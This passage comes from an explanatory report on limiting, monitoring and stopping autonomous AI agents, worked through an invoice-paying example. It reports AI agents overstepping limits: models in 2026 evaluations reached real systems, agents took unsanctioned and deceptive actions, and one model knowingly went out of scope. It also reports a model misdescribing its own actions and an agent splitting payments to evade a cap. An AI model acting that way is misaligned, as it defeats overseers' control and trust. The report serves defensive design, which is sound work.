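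The hourly limit greatly reduces the worst loss. If the system instead paid invoices as they arrived, at 100 an hour over an eight-hour day, the same fault could cost €1.5 million. However, spreading payments over the night can lengthen the stop time. If the clerks leave at six and return at eight the next morning, and nothing else can stop the agent, the stop time could be fourteen hours and the worst loss €2.8 million. The company would then need a monitor that can halt payments without a person, or a much lower limit at night.

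Stop time is also the least certain of the three numbers. The company sets the cap and the rate, but it can only estimate how long a fault will go unnoticed. A limit on total spending doesn't depend on that estimate. If the average invoice is €400, an ordinary day's payments come to €320,000, so the company might allow €350,000 in any 24 hours. The worst overnight loss then falls from €2.8 million to €350,000. The company can't set the limit much lower without delaying legitimate payments, so the limit depends on its normal volume of business.

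A horizon limits how much the agent can do between checkpoints. If the agent must stop for a checkpoint every hour, it can send at most 40 payments, worth up to €200,000, before the next one. The loss is limited to that amount only if the checkpoint would reveal the fault. A checkpoint that compares each payment with the account on file won't catch the fraud if the account on file is the thief's.

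The calculation also covers only money paid out wrongly. It gives a loss of €0 if the agent puts every supplier on hold and they go unpaid, or if it sends an email that reveals bank details. These harms need separate limits, such as a maximum number of holds per day. The figure is for one company, so it doesn't measure the total loss if many companies use the same agent and it fails at all of them at once.

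The owners decide whether a worst loss of €600,000 is tolerable. If it's too much, they can lower the cap to €1,000, which reduces the worst loss to €120,000 but sends every invoice above €1,000 to a clerk. They can then weigh each reduction in risk against a rough estimate of the extra clerk time it requires.

### Payments and agents that each stay within their limits

The €5,000 cap is meant to ensure that a clerk sees large payments, but a fraudster can get around it by splitting a large sum across several invoices. A fraudster who wants €60,000 can send twelve invoices for €5,000 each, and if they match open orders, the agent can pay them all in eighteen minutes without a clerk seeing any. Splitting the sum doesn't raise the €600,000 limit, which already assumes that every payment is at the cap.

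An agent can get around a cap on payment value even when no fraudster is involved. Given a valid invoice for €12,000, it might work out that three payments of €4,000 will go through, and treat the task as done. A cap on value alone is therefore not enough, and Hsu and colleagues' catalogue of controls also includes caps on volume and velocity. The company could add a limit of €5,000 per receiving account per week, above which a clerk must approve payments. The limit should apply to the account, not the supplier name, because one person can trade under several names.

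Formal definitions can miss the same problem. Under Tuan and Sanyal's definition, a run complies with its envelope if every step satisfies the permissions, the domain, the safety properties and the rules. Twelve small payments can each pass that test even if their total is too large. The definition still works if the system's state includes a running total for each account, because a safety property can then refer to it, but someone has to add that total to the state.

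Several agents together can also do things that none of them is allowed to do alone. Suppose the company tries to reduce the danger by using two agents, one that may change supplier records but not make payments, and another that may make payments but not change records. A forged email leads the first agent to enter a new account, and the second pays the account on file. Together they have redirected a supplier's money, although each stayed within its limits. Dividing duties between two people, as accountants do, only helps if the second person has a chance of noticing what the first one missed.

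Hsu and colleagues call these composite actions, and want companies to record and test them for the whole system. They also count the messages, tasks and access rights that pass between agents as part of the domain. For the invoice company, the most reliable fix is to have the payment system itself check whether anyone has confirmed an account, so that it doesn't matter which agent changed the record. The hourly limit should also be in the payment system, where a single limit of 40 would apply to all agents combined. If five payment agents each had their own limit of 40, they could send 200 payments an hour, and the worst loss over three hours would rise to €3 million.

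### Limits in instructions and limits in software

All these calculations assume that the limits hold. If the €5,000 cap existed only in the agent's instructions, the first number in the calculation would have no maximum, and the worst loss would be the entire bank balance. Tuan and Sanyal point out that limits set only by instructions work only with some probability, and that an agent can ignore them under attack or in unusual cases. Three cases from 2026 show how this happens.

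Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The tests were simulated hacking exercises. In six runs, models went online and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that supplied the test environment had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the information they had to find.

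The sentence about internet access described a barrier that didn't exist, and it may have made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. An invoice agent told that clerks have confirmed every account on file would have a similar reason to pay an account nobody had checked. The three models also reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The newest stopped, one reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and the oldest identified a real system as real and carried on. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions about newer models from three incidents, but their different reactions are enough to show that a company can't rely on an agent to correct a false description of its environment.

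The second case comes from the *Incident Report* (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which covers 122 runs of a security challenge across seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, some of them attempts at deception. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and it had switched off safety filters that the public versions of these models have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the agents were deliberately given internet access. AISI had allowed it so that they could download tools, but hadn't set an operating envelope to limit what else they could do with it.

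An earlier agent had also left accounts, material and an offer to collaborate on a public website, and some later agents found them and reused the accounts and material. The runs were meant to be independent, so the testers had not planned for any channel between them. An invoice company could overlook a similar channel if two of its agents can write to the same supplier record.

The AISI case also shows that stop time can be much longer than response time. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July, but the activity had started on 25 July, so the stop time was closer to three days when counted from the first wrong action. At the invoice company's cap and hourly rate, three days of wrong payments would come to €14.4 million.

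Better instructions might have helped both organisations, but later tests count against relying on instructions alone. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope, and AISI acknowledges that it hadn't told the agents to stay away from real people. But according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, AISI later found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes continued against simulated targets after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope. In some runs, the model reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, because it seemed harmless or nobody had specifically forbidden it. These were simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have suspected this.

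OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra completed one serious kind of unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Both findings could be correct because they come from different tests, and a model can stay in scope more often overall but still leave it more often where the consequences are worst.

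The third case concerns the next version. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, and in some tests inaccurately described what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had also become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early, and that OpenAI finds it hard to balance this persistence with staying within the authorised task. With a model that tries harder to get invoices paid, the invoice agent is probably also more likely to discover that a €12,000 invoice will go through in three parts.

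OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Cutting off access is a software limit, so it holds whether or not training has made the models better at respecting their scope.

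Instructions are still worth writing, since an agent that rarely tries to exceed its limits is safer than one that often tries. But when a company calculates its worst loss, it should count only the limits that software outside the agent enforces. It should also check that these limits work on the running system, for example by trying to send a payment of €5,001, because Anthropic's documented barrier was missing for months before anyone noticed.

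### Ceilings for many agents, and changes that void the claim

Checking each agent's limits individually becomes impractical when staff can build their own agents. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents on a shared platform. They propose a separate claim for such a platform that sets upper limits for every agent built on it. Under this claim, no agent may exceed a stated autonomy tier without passing a gate, use an action class outside a stated set, or reach data outside its authorised context. The platform must also keep an unalterable record of the limits that applied in each session.

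One counterexample refutes the claim, so testers can attack the platform directly instead of sampling agents. If the claim holds, each agent inherits the ceiling, and its owner needs to justify only what is specific to that agent. The ceiling covers only containment, so an agent can stay below it and still do its job badly. It also concentrates the risk, because if the platform's claim fails, the claims of all the agents that rely on it fail too. For the invoice company, a sensible ceiling would make A9 unavailable to every agent except the one that pays invoices.

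An envelope also goes out of date. Hsu and colleagues list changes that would ordinarily void a claim:

- use in a new domain, such as invoices from another country
- a more consequential class of action, such as regulatory filings
- the loss of a critical control, such as the check on new accounts
- new access rights or a new owner
- new routes by which agents can delegate to each other
- a change to the model or its surrounding program that could alter tested behaviour

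In their two worked examples, the claim also expires after a month even if nothing changes. They suggest a company could go further and automatically revoke every claim after a set number of days unless someone renews it.

A change of model will probably be the most frequent trigger. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that an upgrade that improves the agent's work may also make it less likely to stay within its limits. Bensalem and colleagues note that the safety argument keeps its structure after such a change, but the company has to measure the probabilities in it again. The same is true of the invoice agent's worst loss. A new model doesn't change the cap or the hourly rate, because both are set in the payment system, but it may change how often the agent pays the wrong account. It may also change the stop time, if its mistakes are harder to notice than the old model's.

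## Monitoring and stopping an agent while it runs

A payment system can refuse a payment that is too large, but it can't detect that a €4,800 payment within every limit is going to a thief. A fault of this kind continues until someone or something stops the agent. The third premise in the case for letting an agent act without confirmation is that the agent is stopped in time, through a mechanism it cannot override. Control engineers have worked on the same problem for decades because they also want to use controllers that are too complex to verify.

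### A simple controller behind a complex one

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor in another jet shouted over the radio for him to recover. An automatic system then detected that the aircraft was about to crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce *runtime assurance*, in which a separate mechanism checks the commands of the main controller, human or software, and replaces them when safety requires it.

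A well-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in 2001. Sha explains it with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose programmers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they can't verify. They let the fast program reorder the list, but not add, change or delete items, and they give it a time limit. They can then check that the list is in order with one pass through it. If the fast program runs out of time or leaves the list out of order, the slow one sorts it instead, so the result is correct whatever faults the fast program has.

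A flight controller's commands are harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is the right one. Simplex therefore checks only whether the system could still recover after it:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A decision module predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the simple, trusted controller could keep the system safe from that state, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one.
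4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.
5. Once the system is stable again, the decision module hands control back.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller runs sophisticated software that was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

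The switch has to happen while recovery is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can no longer brake in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies all the limits, and *recoverable* if the simple controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. A common technique is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin equal to the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between checks, and to switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller region.

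The same calculation works for money. Suppose a monitor has to enforce the invoice company's limit of €350,000 a day and reads the running total every fifteen minutes. The agent can release 40 payments of €5,000 in an hour, or €200,000, so the monitor has to switch at:

€350,000 − (€200,000 per hour × 0.25 hours) = €300,000

Waiting until the total reached €350,000 could let nearly €400,000 go out. The simple controller could hold all unreleased payments. A more useful one might be a short conventional program that pays an invoice only if it matches its order exactly and the receiving account hasn't changed for a year.

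Sha lists three conditions for the design to work. First, faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part or the switch. Second, the simple part must run on time. Third, it must keep working under all the faults the engineers assumed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the safety controller and the decision module must run in every control cycle, so a crash of the operating system beneath them removes the protection. An invoice monitor that runs inside the agent's own program has the same weakness. It would also fail the third condition if the agent had enough access to change the monitor's settings.

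Runtime assurance is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on how the main controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller, which would suit a company that expects a new language model every few months. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, and that the guarantee fails if the real system differs too much from their model of it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the same difficulty, since a switching rule can only be as good as the description of the recoverable region.

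ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for complex functions, including off-the-shelf functions that were not developed to traditional aerospace standards. A language model bought from a supplier is such an off-the-shelf function, although the standard was written for aircraft.

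Simplex is harder to apply to the invoice agent for two reasons. It relies on measurements such as an aircraft's altitude, and no sensor can measure who owns a bank account. It can also let a poor command through because the simple controller can correct for it later, but nothing can reliably undo a payment to a thief. The company therefore needs to check the agent's output before releasing each payment, much as in the sorting example. A program can fully check that a list is in order, but it can check only parts of what makes a payment right, such as whether the invoice matches an order and whether someone has confirmed the account.

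### Rules that stopping can enforce

A monitor that can only stop an agent cannot enforce every rule. Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor which watches a program's steps and can halt it can enforce only *safety properties*. These are rules that a run breaks at a definite point, after which nothing can undo the violation. An example is "no payment to an unconfirmed account". To enforce this rule, the monitor must remember which accounts someone has confirmed and halt the agent before it pays any other.

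A monitor can never report a violation of the rule "every valid invoice is eventually paid", because the agent might still pay an overdue invoice later. Adding a deadline fixes this. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) handles such rules with a countdown that starts when the duty arises, resets when the system fulfils it, and signals a violation if it runs out. In one of its traffic rules, a car has 100 control cycles, or ten seconds, to move off after a light turns green and the way is clear. The invoice company could start a 30-day countdown for each valid invoice.

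The countdown makes a missed deadline detectable, but stopping the agent won't prevent one, because someone or something still has to pay the invoice by its due date. The company's monitor must therefore be able to block incorrect payments and pass those that are nearly late to a clerk or the simple payment program.

Schneider's result also implies that a monitor cannot enforce strict secrecy. Whether an email reveals a supplier's details can depend on what the agent would have written if those details had been different, and a monitor observes only the run that happened. Software can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as the data-flow rule for Doshi and colleagues' calendar agent, but this also blocks some harmless messages.

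### Fixed rules, predictions and second models

Monitors for AI agents differ mainly in how they decide that something is wrong. The simplest monitors use fixed rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language in which each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. Before any money transfer, for example, one rule asks the user for approval if the recipient is not a verified family member. Other rules can stop the run, carry out a preset action, or have the model re-examine its plan.

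Wang, Poskitt and Sun report that their rules caught over 90% of unsafe code in RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 risky instructions for coding agents. They counted 422 attempts to run code, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The share rises to 91% after excluding two categories in which the code turned out not to contain the intended fault. People who inspected the flagged programs found 58 harmless. Because all the instructions were risky, the test doesn't measure how often the rules would raise false alarms in ordinary work.

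On SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks, the rules prevented every hazardous action in ten categories, and the agent's completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Each check took under three milliseconds, in runs that lasted ten to twenty-five seconds. However, people had written the rules from the test sets' own descriptions of the risks, so the results show only that rules work well against hazards someone has already identified. The invoice company's hazard analysis is also limited to such hazards.

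Rules that a language model wrote from a tenth of the examples still caught 87% of the risky code. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Another was too broad and banned pouring any liquid, which would stop the agent from watering a plant.

Fixed rules usually respond when a violation is about to happen. ProbGuard tries to respond earlier, by estimating from past runs how likely the agent is to stay safe. Experts first choose a few yes-or-no facts that describe the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The program then counts how often past runs moved from each combination of facts to each other one. It estimates the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* as

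P(i → j) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of past moves from *i* to *j*, nᵢ is the number of all moves from *i*, and kᵢ is the number of states that can follow *i*. Suppose the invoice agent has met a changed, unconfirmed account 98 times, and went on to pay it four times instead of waiting. With two possible next states, the estimate is 5/100, or 5%. The added 1 ensures that a possible move doesn't get a probability of zero just because nobody has seen it yet. From these figures, the monitor calculates the probability that the whole run will stay safe, and it intervenes if that falls below a chosen threshold.

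ProbGuard tested its monitor on household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. The monitor ends the run in "stop" mode and adds a warning to the agent's prompt in "reflect" mode.

| Monitor | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
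| Reflect | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting reduced the share of unsafe runs by 38 percentage points but also reduced task completion by 49 points, so the agent became safer largely by not doing its job. Reflect mode seems to offer a better tradeoff and can make an agent safer, but the agent can ignore its warning. It therefore doesn't satisfy a premise that requires a mechanism the agent cannot override.

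The driving tests show a similar trade-off, although the driving software was not a language-model agent. The longest warning came 38.7 seconds before a collision, but at a threshold that also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At the threshold with no false alarms, warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds before a collision. The shortest would be useless, since one check takes about 0.1 seconds (checks in the household tests took under 0.05 seconds). Even the weaker form of the statistical guarantee for the estimates needs at least 185 recorded runs, and the tests used 30 per scenario. The guarantee also wouldn't cover a badly chosen set of facts. For example, if the experts leave out whether anyone has confirmed the account, the prediction will be unreliable however many invoices are recorded.

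A second language model can judge questions that rules and counts handle poorly, such as whether a supplier's email sounds like an attempt to hurry a payment. Bensalem and colleagues cite ShieldAgent, a guard that extracts rules from policy documents and reasons about which of them apply. It reached a rule recall of 90.1%, so it missed about one rule in ten. Anthropic's classifier for tool calls in Claude Code is a commercial example of automated judgement. A model takes much longer to answer than a fixed rule, which runs in a few milliseconds, but a second or two hardly matters for an invoice due next week. A greater worry than the delay is that a judge built on the same model as the agent may share its errors.

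A judge can review a single action or a whole sequence, but it can spot a large sum split across several invoices only by reviewing the sequence. Bensalem and colleagues read two benchmarks of agent misuse as evidence that deployment begins to look plausible when monitoring covers several steps.

A judge can also read the agent's written reasoning, if there is any. This would have helped in the AISI simulations where GPT-6 Astra knowingly went out of scope, but GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions, which is a reason for caution. Reasoning that mentions a forbidden step is a good reason to raise an alarm, but harmless reasoning is weak evidence that the action is harmless. A monitor for payments should therefore base its decision on the payment request and the supplier's record, and use the reasoning only to add alarms.

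### Why most alarms are false

A monitor that does well in tests can still raise mostly false alarms in use, because hazardous actions are much rarer there than in the tests. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are hazardous, and the monitor catches 95% of the hazardous actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. It would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

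| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only one alarm in 106 is real. Catching every hazardous action would add only five more real alarms. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help far more, making about one alarm in twelve real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only one harmless action in about 10,500. Few tests are large enough to establish a rate that low. For example, ProbGuard's result of no false alarms comes from safe runs in six driving scenarios.

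Whether 10,094 alarms are too many depends on how often they come and what each one triggers. The invoice agent makes a million payments in 1,250 working days, or about five years. The monitor therefore raises eight alarms a day, with a real one every thirteen working days. If an alarm holds only the payment in question, and a clerk needs five minutes to check it, the checks take forty minutes a day. The clerk may stop looking closely after a hundred false alarms. If every alarm stopped the whole agent, it would stop eight times a day, nearly always because of a false alarm.

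This suggests a graded response. One alarm could hold one payment, and three within ten minutes could hold all payments, since scattered false alarms would rarely cluster that closely by chance. The number of alarms also depends on which actions the company monitors. If the monitor checked five tool calls for every invoice, with the same false-alarm rate for each, it would raise about forty alarms a day instead of eight. The extra alarms would mostly concern lookups and drafts, which do little harm.

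The company could also pass every alarm to a second check. If that check has the same error rates as the first monitor and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, about 90 real and 100 false alarms remain out of the original 10,094, and missed hazards rise from five to about ten. If the errors are correlated, the second check may repeat the first one's mistakes and remove far fewer false alarms.

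### When stopping does harm

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause a loss even when the alarm is correct. To pay an invoice, for example, an agent has to release the payment and mark the invoice as paid. If the monitor stops it between the two steps, the records show an unpaid invoice, and the clerk who takes over may pay it again. If the agent marks the invoice first, a stop between the steps leaves an unpaid invoice recorded as paid, and the supplier will probably be the first to notice the missing payment.

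Databases solve part of this problem with *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the agent stops halfway through changing a supplier's bank code and account number, the database restores both old values. But a transaction in the company's database doesn't cover payments made through the bank, so the company can give each invoice a unique reference and have the payment system reject a second payment with the same reference. A clerk can then safely retry any payment that looks unfinished.

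*Rollback*, the return to an earlier state, needs a copy made before the change and a record of what happened afterwards. Restoring last night's supplier database would remove a thief's account, but it would also erase the correct changes clerks made this morning, and it would not recover payments already sent to the thief. The company therefore needs a way to reverse individual changes and a separate procedure for effects outside its own systems, such as asking the bank to recall a payment.

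Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe software that sits between an agent's proposed actions and their execution. For actions that can't be undone, they list four safeguards, which are confirmation beforehand, cancellation where the tool supports it, a replayable record for finding the cause of a failure, and *fail-closed* execution, which means refusing an action unless the check succeeds. They claim no formal guarantee of safety. Failing closed is usually right for payments, but if the monitor breaks down on a Friday evening and isn't repaired until Monday, every payment due that weekend will be late.

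In some situations, doing nothing is dangerous. The F-16's rescue system had to fly the aircraft, because switching off the controls would have caused the crash it was meant to prevent. ProbGuard uses the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. If a monitor ended the run while the agent was still in the kitchen, the agent would comply with the rule but a pot on the stove would still boil dry, so a safe fallback has to turn off the stove.

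Sha's three conditions suggest how to test the invoice company's fallback, which is to hold unreleased payments. The hold has to work without the agent's cooperation, take effect before the next batch goes to the bank, and keep working despite the fault that caused the alarm. If the purchasing system is down, for instance, the clerks can't look up orders either. The company should trigger the hold on an ordinary working day, time it, and count the payments that still go out.

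The test should include the clerks as well as the software. Processing 800 invoices a day at one minute each takes more than thirteen hours. Two clerks working eight-hour days could keep up, but they would have less than three hours a day to spare between them, so clearing a single day's backlog would take another five days. A company that has reassigned its clerks because the agent does their work may no longer have a fallback.

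A full stop shouldn't be the only response. Bensalem and colleagues distinguish normal operation, degraded operation and a *minimal risk condition*, which is a safe state planned in advance. In degraded operation, the invoice agent might keep matching invoices while the simple program makes the payments.

A stopped agent also needs a rule for restarting. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) makes the return to the complex controller a separate switch that depends on how long the trusted controller has been running. Without such a delay, a system near the boundary might switch back and forth. For an agent, someone also has to find the cause of the stop before it resumes, because an input such as a forged email will still be in the mailbox an hour later.

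Suppose the company's monitor recognises a fault within five minutes and its tested hold takes another minute. The stop time is then a tenth of an hour, and the agent can wrongly pay out at most €5,000 × 40 × 0.1 = €20,000. This limit applies only to faults that the monitor recognises. For other faults, the stop time is still three hours and the limit is still €600,000. Monitoring makes large losses less frequent but does not reduce the largest possible loss, so the company still needs the cap, the hourly rate and the spending limit.

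### One layer of checks or three

Bensalem and colleagues base their claim that one layer of checks can't be enough on the information available to each check. Their care robot could have the same plan in two runs, to visit a certain room, but the room could be open in one run and closed for a clinical procedure in the other. A check that uses only the plan must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Even if the room is open in both runs, the robot might bump into someone on the way in only one of them, which nobody can check until it moves.

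They conclude that a system must check authorisation before acting, conditions after observing them, and movement while it is under way. A design with fewer than three separately certified stages either fails one of these requirements or rebuilds the three stages inside a single component.

The three layers check different things, so they aren't backups for one another. The system is safe only if all three succeed. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are their probabilities of success, then whatever the connection between their failures,

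P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of the three layers works in 99% of runs, the system is safe in at least 97% of runs. Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter bound, which adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. That formula gives too high a minimum if all three layers can fail at once. For example, if the layers only ever fail together, in 1% of runs, the system is safe in 99% of runs, but the formula gives a minimum of 100%. The simpler bound is therefore the better choice for layers that share a language model.

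The case for a single guardrail is that one component is easier to build well. Dong, Mu and colleagues argued in 2024 for a filter on a model's inputs and outputs that is built from explicit requirements, combines learned and rule-based parts, and is certified statistically. Two of them, Yi Dong and Xiaowei Huang, have since joined Bensalem in arguing that even such a filter isn't enough. But adding layers can increase false alarms. If each of three layers independently raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless payments, the invoice company gets about 24 alarms a day instead of eight. Bensalem and colleagues accept that each layer also adds delay and makes the overall estimate more uncertain. They present their architecture as a sketch and report no experiment comparing it with a single strong guardrail.

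For invoices, the dispute is partly about what counts as one layer. A filter that reads only the model's text can't determine whether anyone has confirmed an account. A check inside the payment system can look up the order, the account and the running totals together. It can wait until just before release because the company can still withdraw the payment then, whereas the robot needs earlier checks because its first movements may already do harm. One well-built check at the point of release could therefore cover all three stages for payments, which is consistent with Bensalem and colleagues' argument. It wouldn't cover actions outside the payment system, such as sending an email that reveals a supplier's bank details, so the mailbox needs its own check.

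## Human confirmation and how well it works

With its caps, monitor and tested hold in place, the invoice company can consider dropping the clerk's approval. It would lose the clerk's checks, which could catch most errors or almost none. The company therefore needs a way to compare the value of those checks with the cost of the clerk.

### When asking pays

Asking a person to confirm an action pays when

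c × p × L > r

Here c is the *catch rate*, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops; p is the probability that the action is wrong; L is the loss if a wrong action goes through; and r is the cost of one review.

If a €5,000 payment has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the company loses €5 on average without a review. A five-minute review by a clerk who costs €24 an hour adds €2, so the clerk has to catch at least 40% of errors to cover the cost. Before the cost of the review, a clerk who catches 60% of errors saves €3 on average, while one who catches 20% saves only €1.

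| Catch rate | Average saving on a €5,000 payment | Smallest payment worth reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | €3.00 | €3,333 |
| 40% | €2.00 | €5,000 |
| 20% | €1.00 | €10,000 |
| 5% | €0.25 | €40,000 |

On the average invoice of €400, even a perfect reviewer would save only 40 cents. But the saving depends as much on the chance of error as on the amount. If one in 50 invoices that don't match their orders is wrong, the reviewer who catches 20% of errors saves an average of €20 on a €5,000 invoice of this kind. Asking a reviewer to confirm a few suspicious payments can therefore save more than it costs, even when asking about every payment would not.

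The rule leaves out the cost of delay and of good payments that the reviewer rejects. It also treats errors as isolated, which undervalues a weak reviewer when a fault affects every payment. If the reviewer has an independent 20% chance of catching each wrong payment, the chance of catching at least one of the first ten is 89%. At 40 payments an hour, the first ten take fifteen minutes and cost at most €50,000, compared with €600,000 if the fault runs for three hours. This advantage disappears if all ten payments look correct on the reviewer's screen.

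### Why supervisors stop looking

The catch rate is the hardest number in the rule to guess, and research on automation suggests that owners will guess too high. Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate the parts of a job they can specify and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people can't watch closely for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. They also lose the skills they would need to take over, because they no longer practice them daily. A clerk who no longer processes invoices will forget what a normal one from each supplier looks like.

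Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured the loss of attention. In half-hour flight simulations, volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for faults, and they had to catch any it missed. After about twenty minutes, volunteers whose system had constant reliability were much worse at this than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. When watching for faults was their only task, volunteers did it very well. *Automation complacency* is the tendency to check a system less closely because it usually works, especially when other tasks compete for attention. A clerk who has other work to do while supervising an agent that pays 999 in 1,000 invoices correctly seems very likely to become complacent.

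Adding a second person to confirm an agent's actions may not help. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation had failed to flag. In a review of the research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency about automation affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

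Most of these experiments, however, involved machines that monitor instruments. An agent that requests approval at least prompts the person to look. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even findings about how people review an AI's suggestions have rarely been tested on autonomous actions.

### How closely people check coding agents

Coding agents provide the best recent evidence, because they ask for permission many times a day. Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 its figure was 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of the invoice agent's payments, of which only one in 1,000 is wrong. More revealingly, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when the question seems worth their time.

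Anthropic also measured how often people catch dangerous commands. An outside firm had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated classifier in Claude Code blocked 89% of the same commands, and adding the testers' rejections would have stopped only six more than the classifier alone.

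At a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewing the €5,000 payment saves 68 cents on average and costs €2. But Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it was making the classifier the default. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so a clerk who handles an employer's money may check more carefully than they did. In a separate test by Anthropic, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which agents had gone beyond what their users wanted.

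Surveys suggest that people know they aren't reading everything. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully, and one said there was no way to go through them all. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that care in one task doesn't always carry over to another. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than others, so awareness of the danger evidently isn't enough. The sample wasn't representative, and the survey can't show what caused the difference.

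Many users eventually let the agent act without asking for confirmation. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, citing an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may have replaced approval of each step with looser supervision, which could work well for code they can restore but less well for payments.

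Some studies have found better catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected each action and, on Yan's figures, blocked roughly 60% of the unwanted ones. That catch rate would justify reviewing the €5,000 payment. But participants had good reason to stay alert because more than a third of the actions were unwanted, whereas the clerk would see one wrong payment in 1,000.

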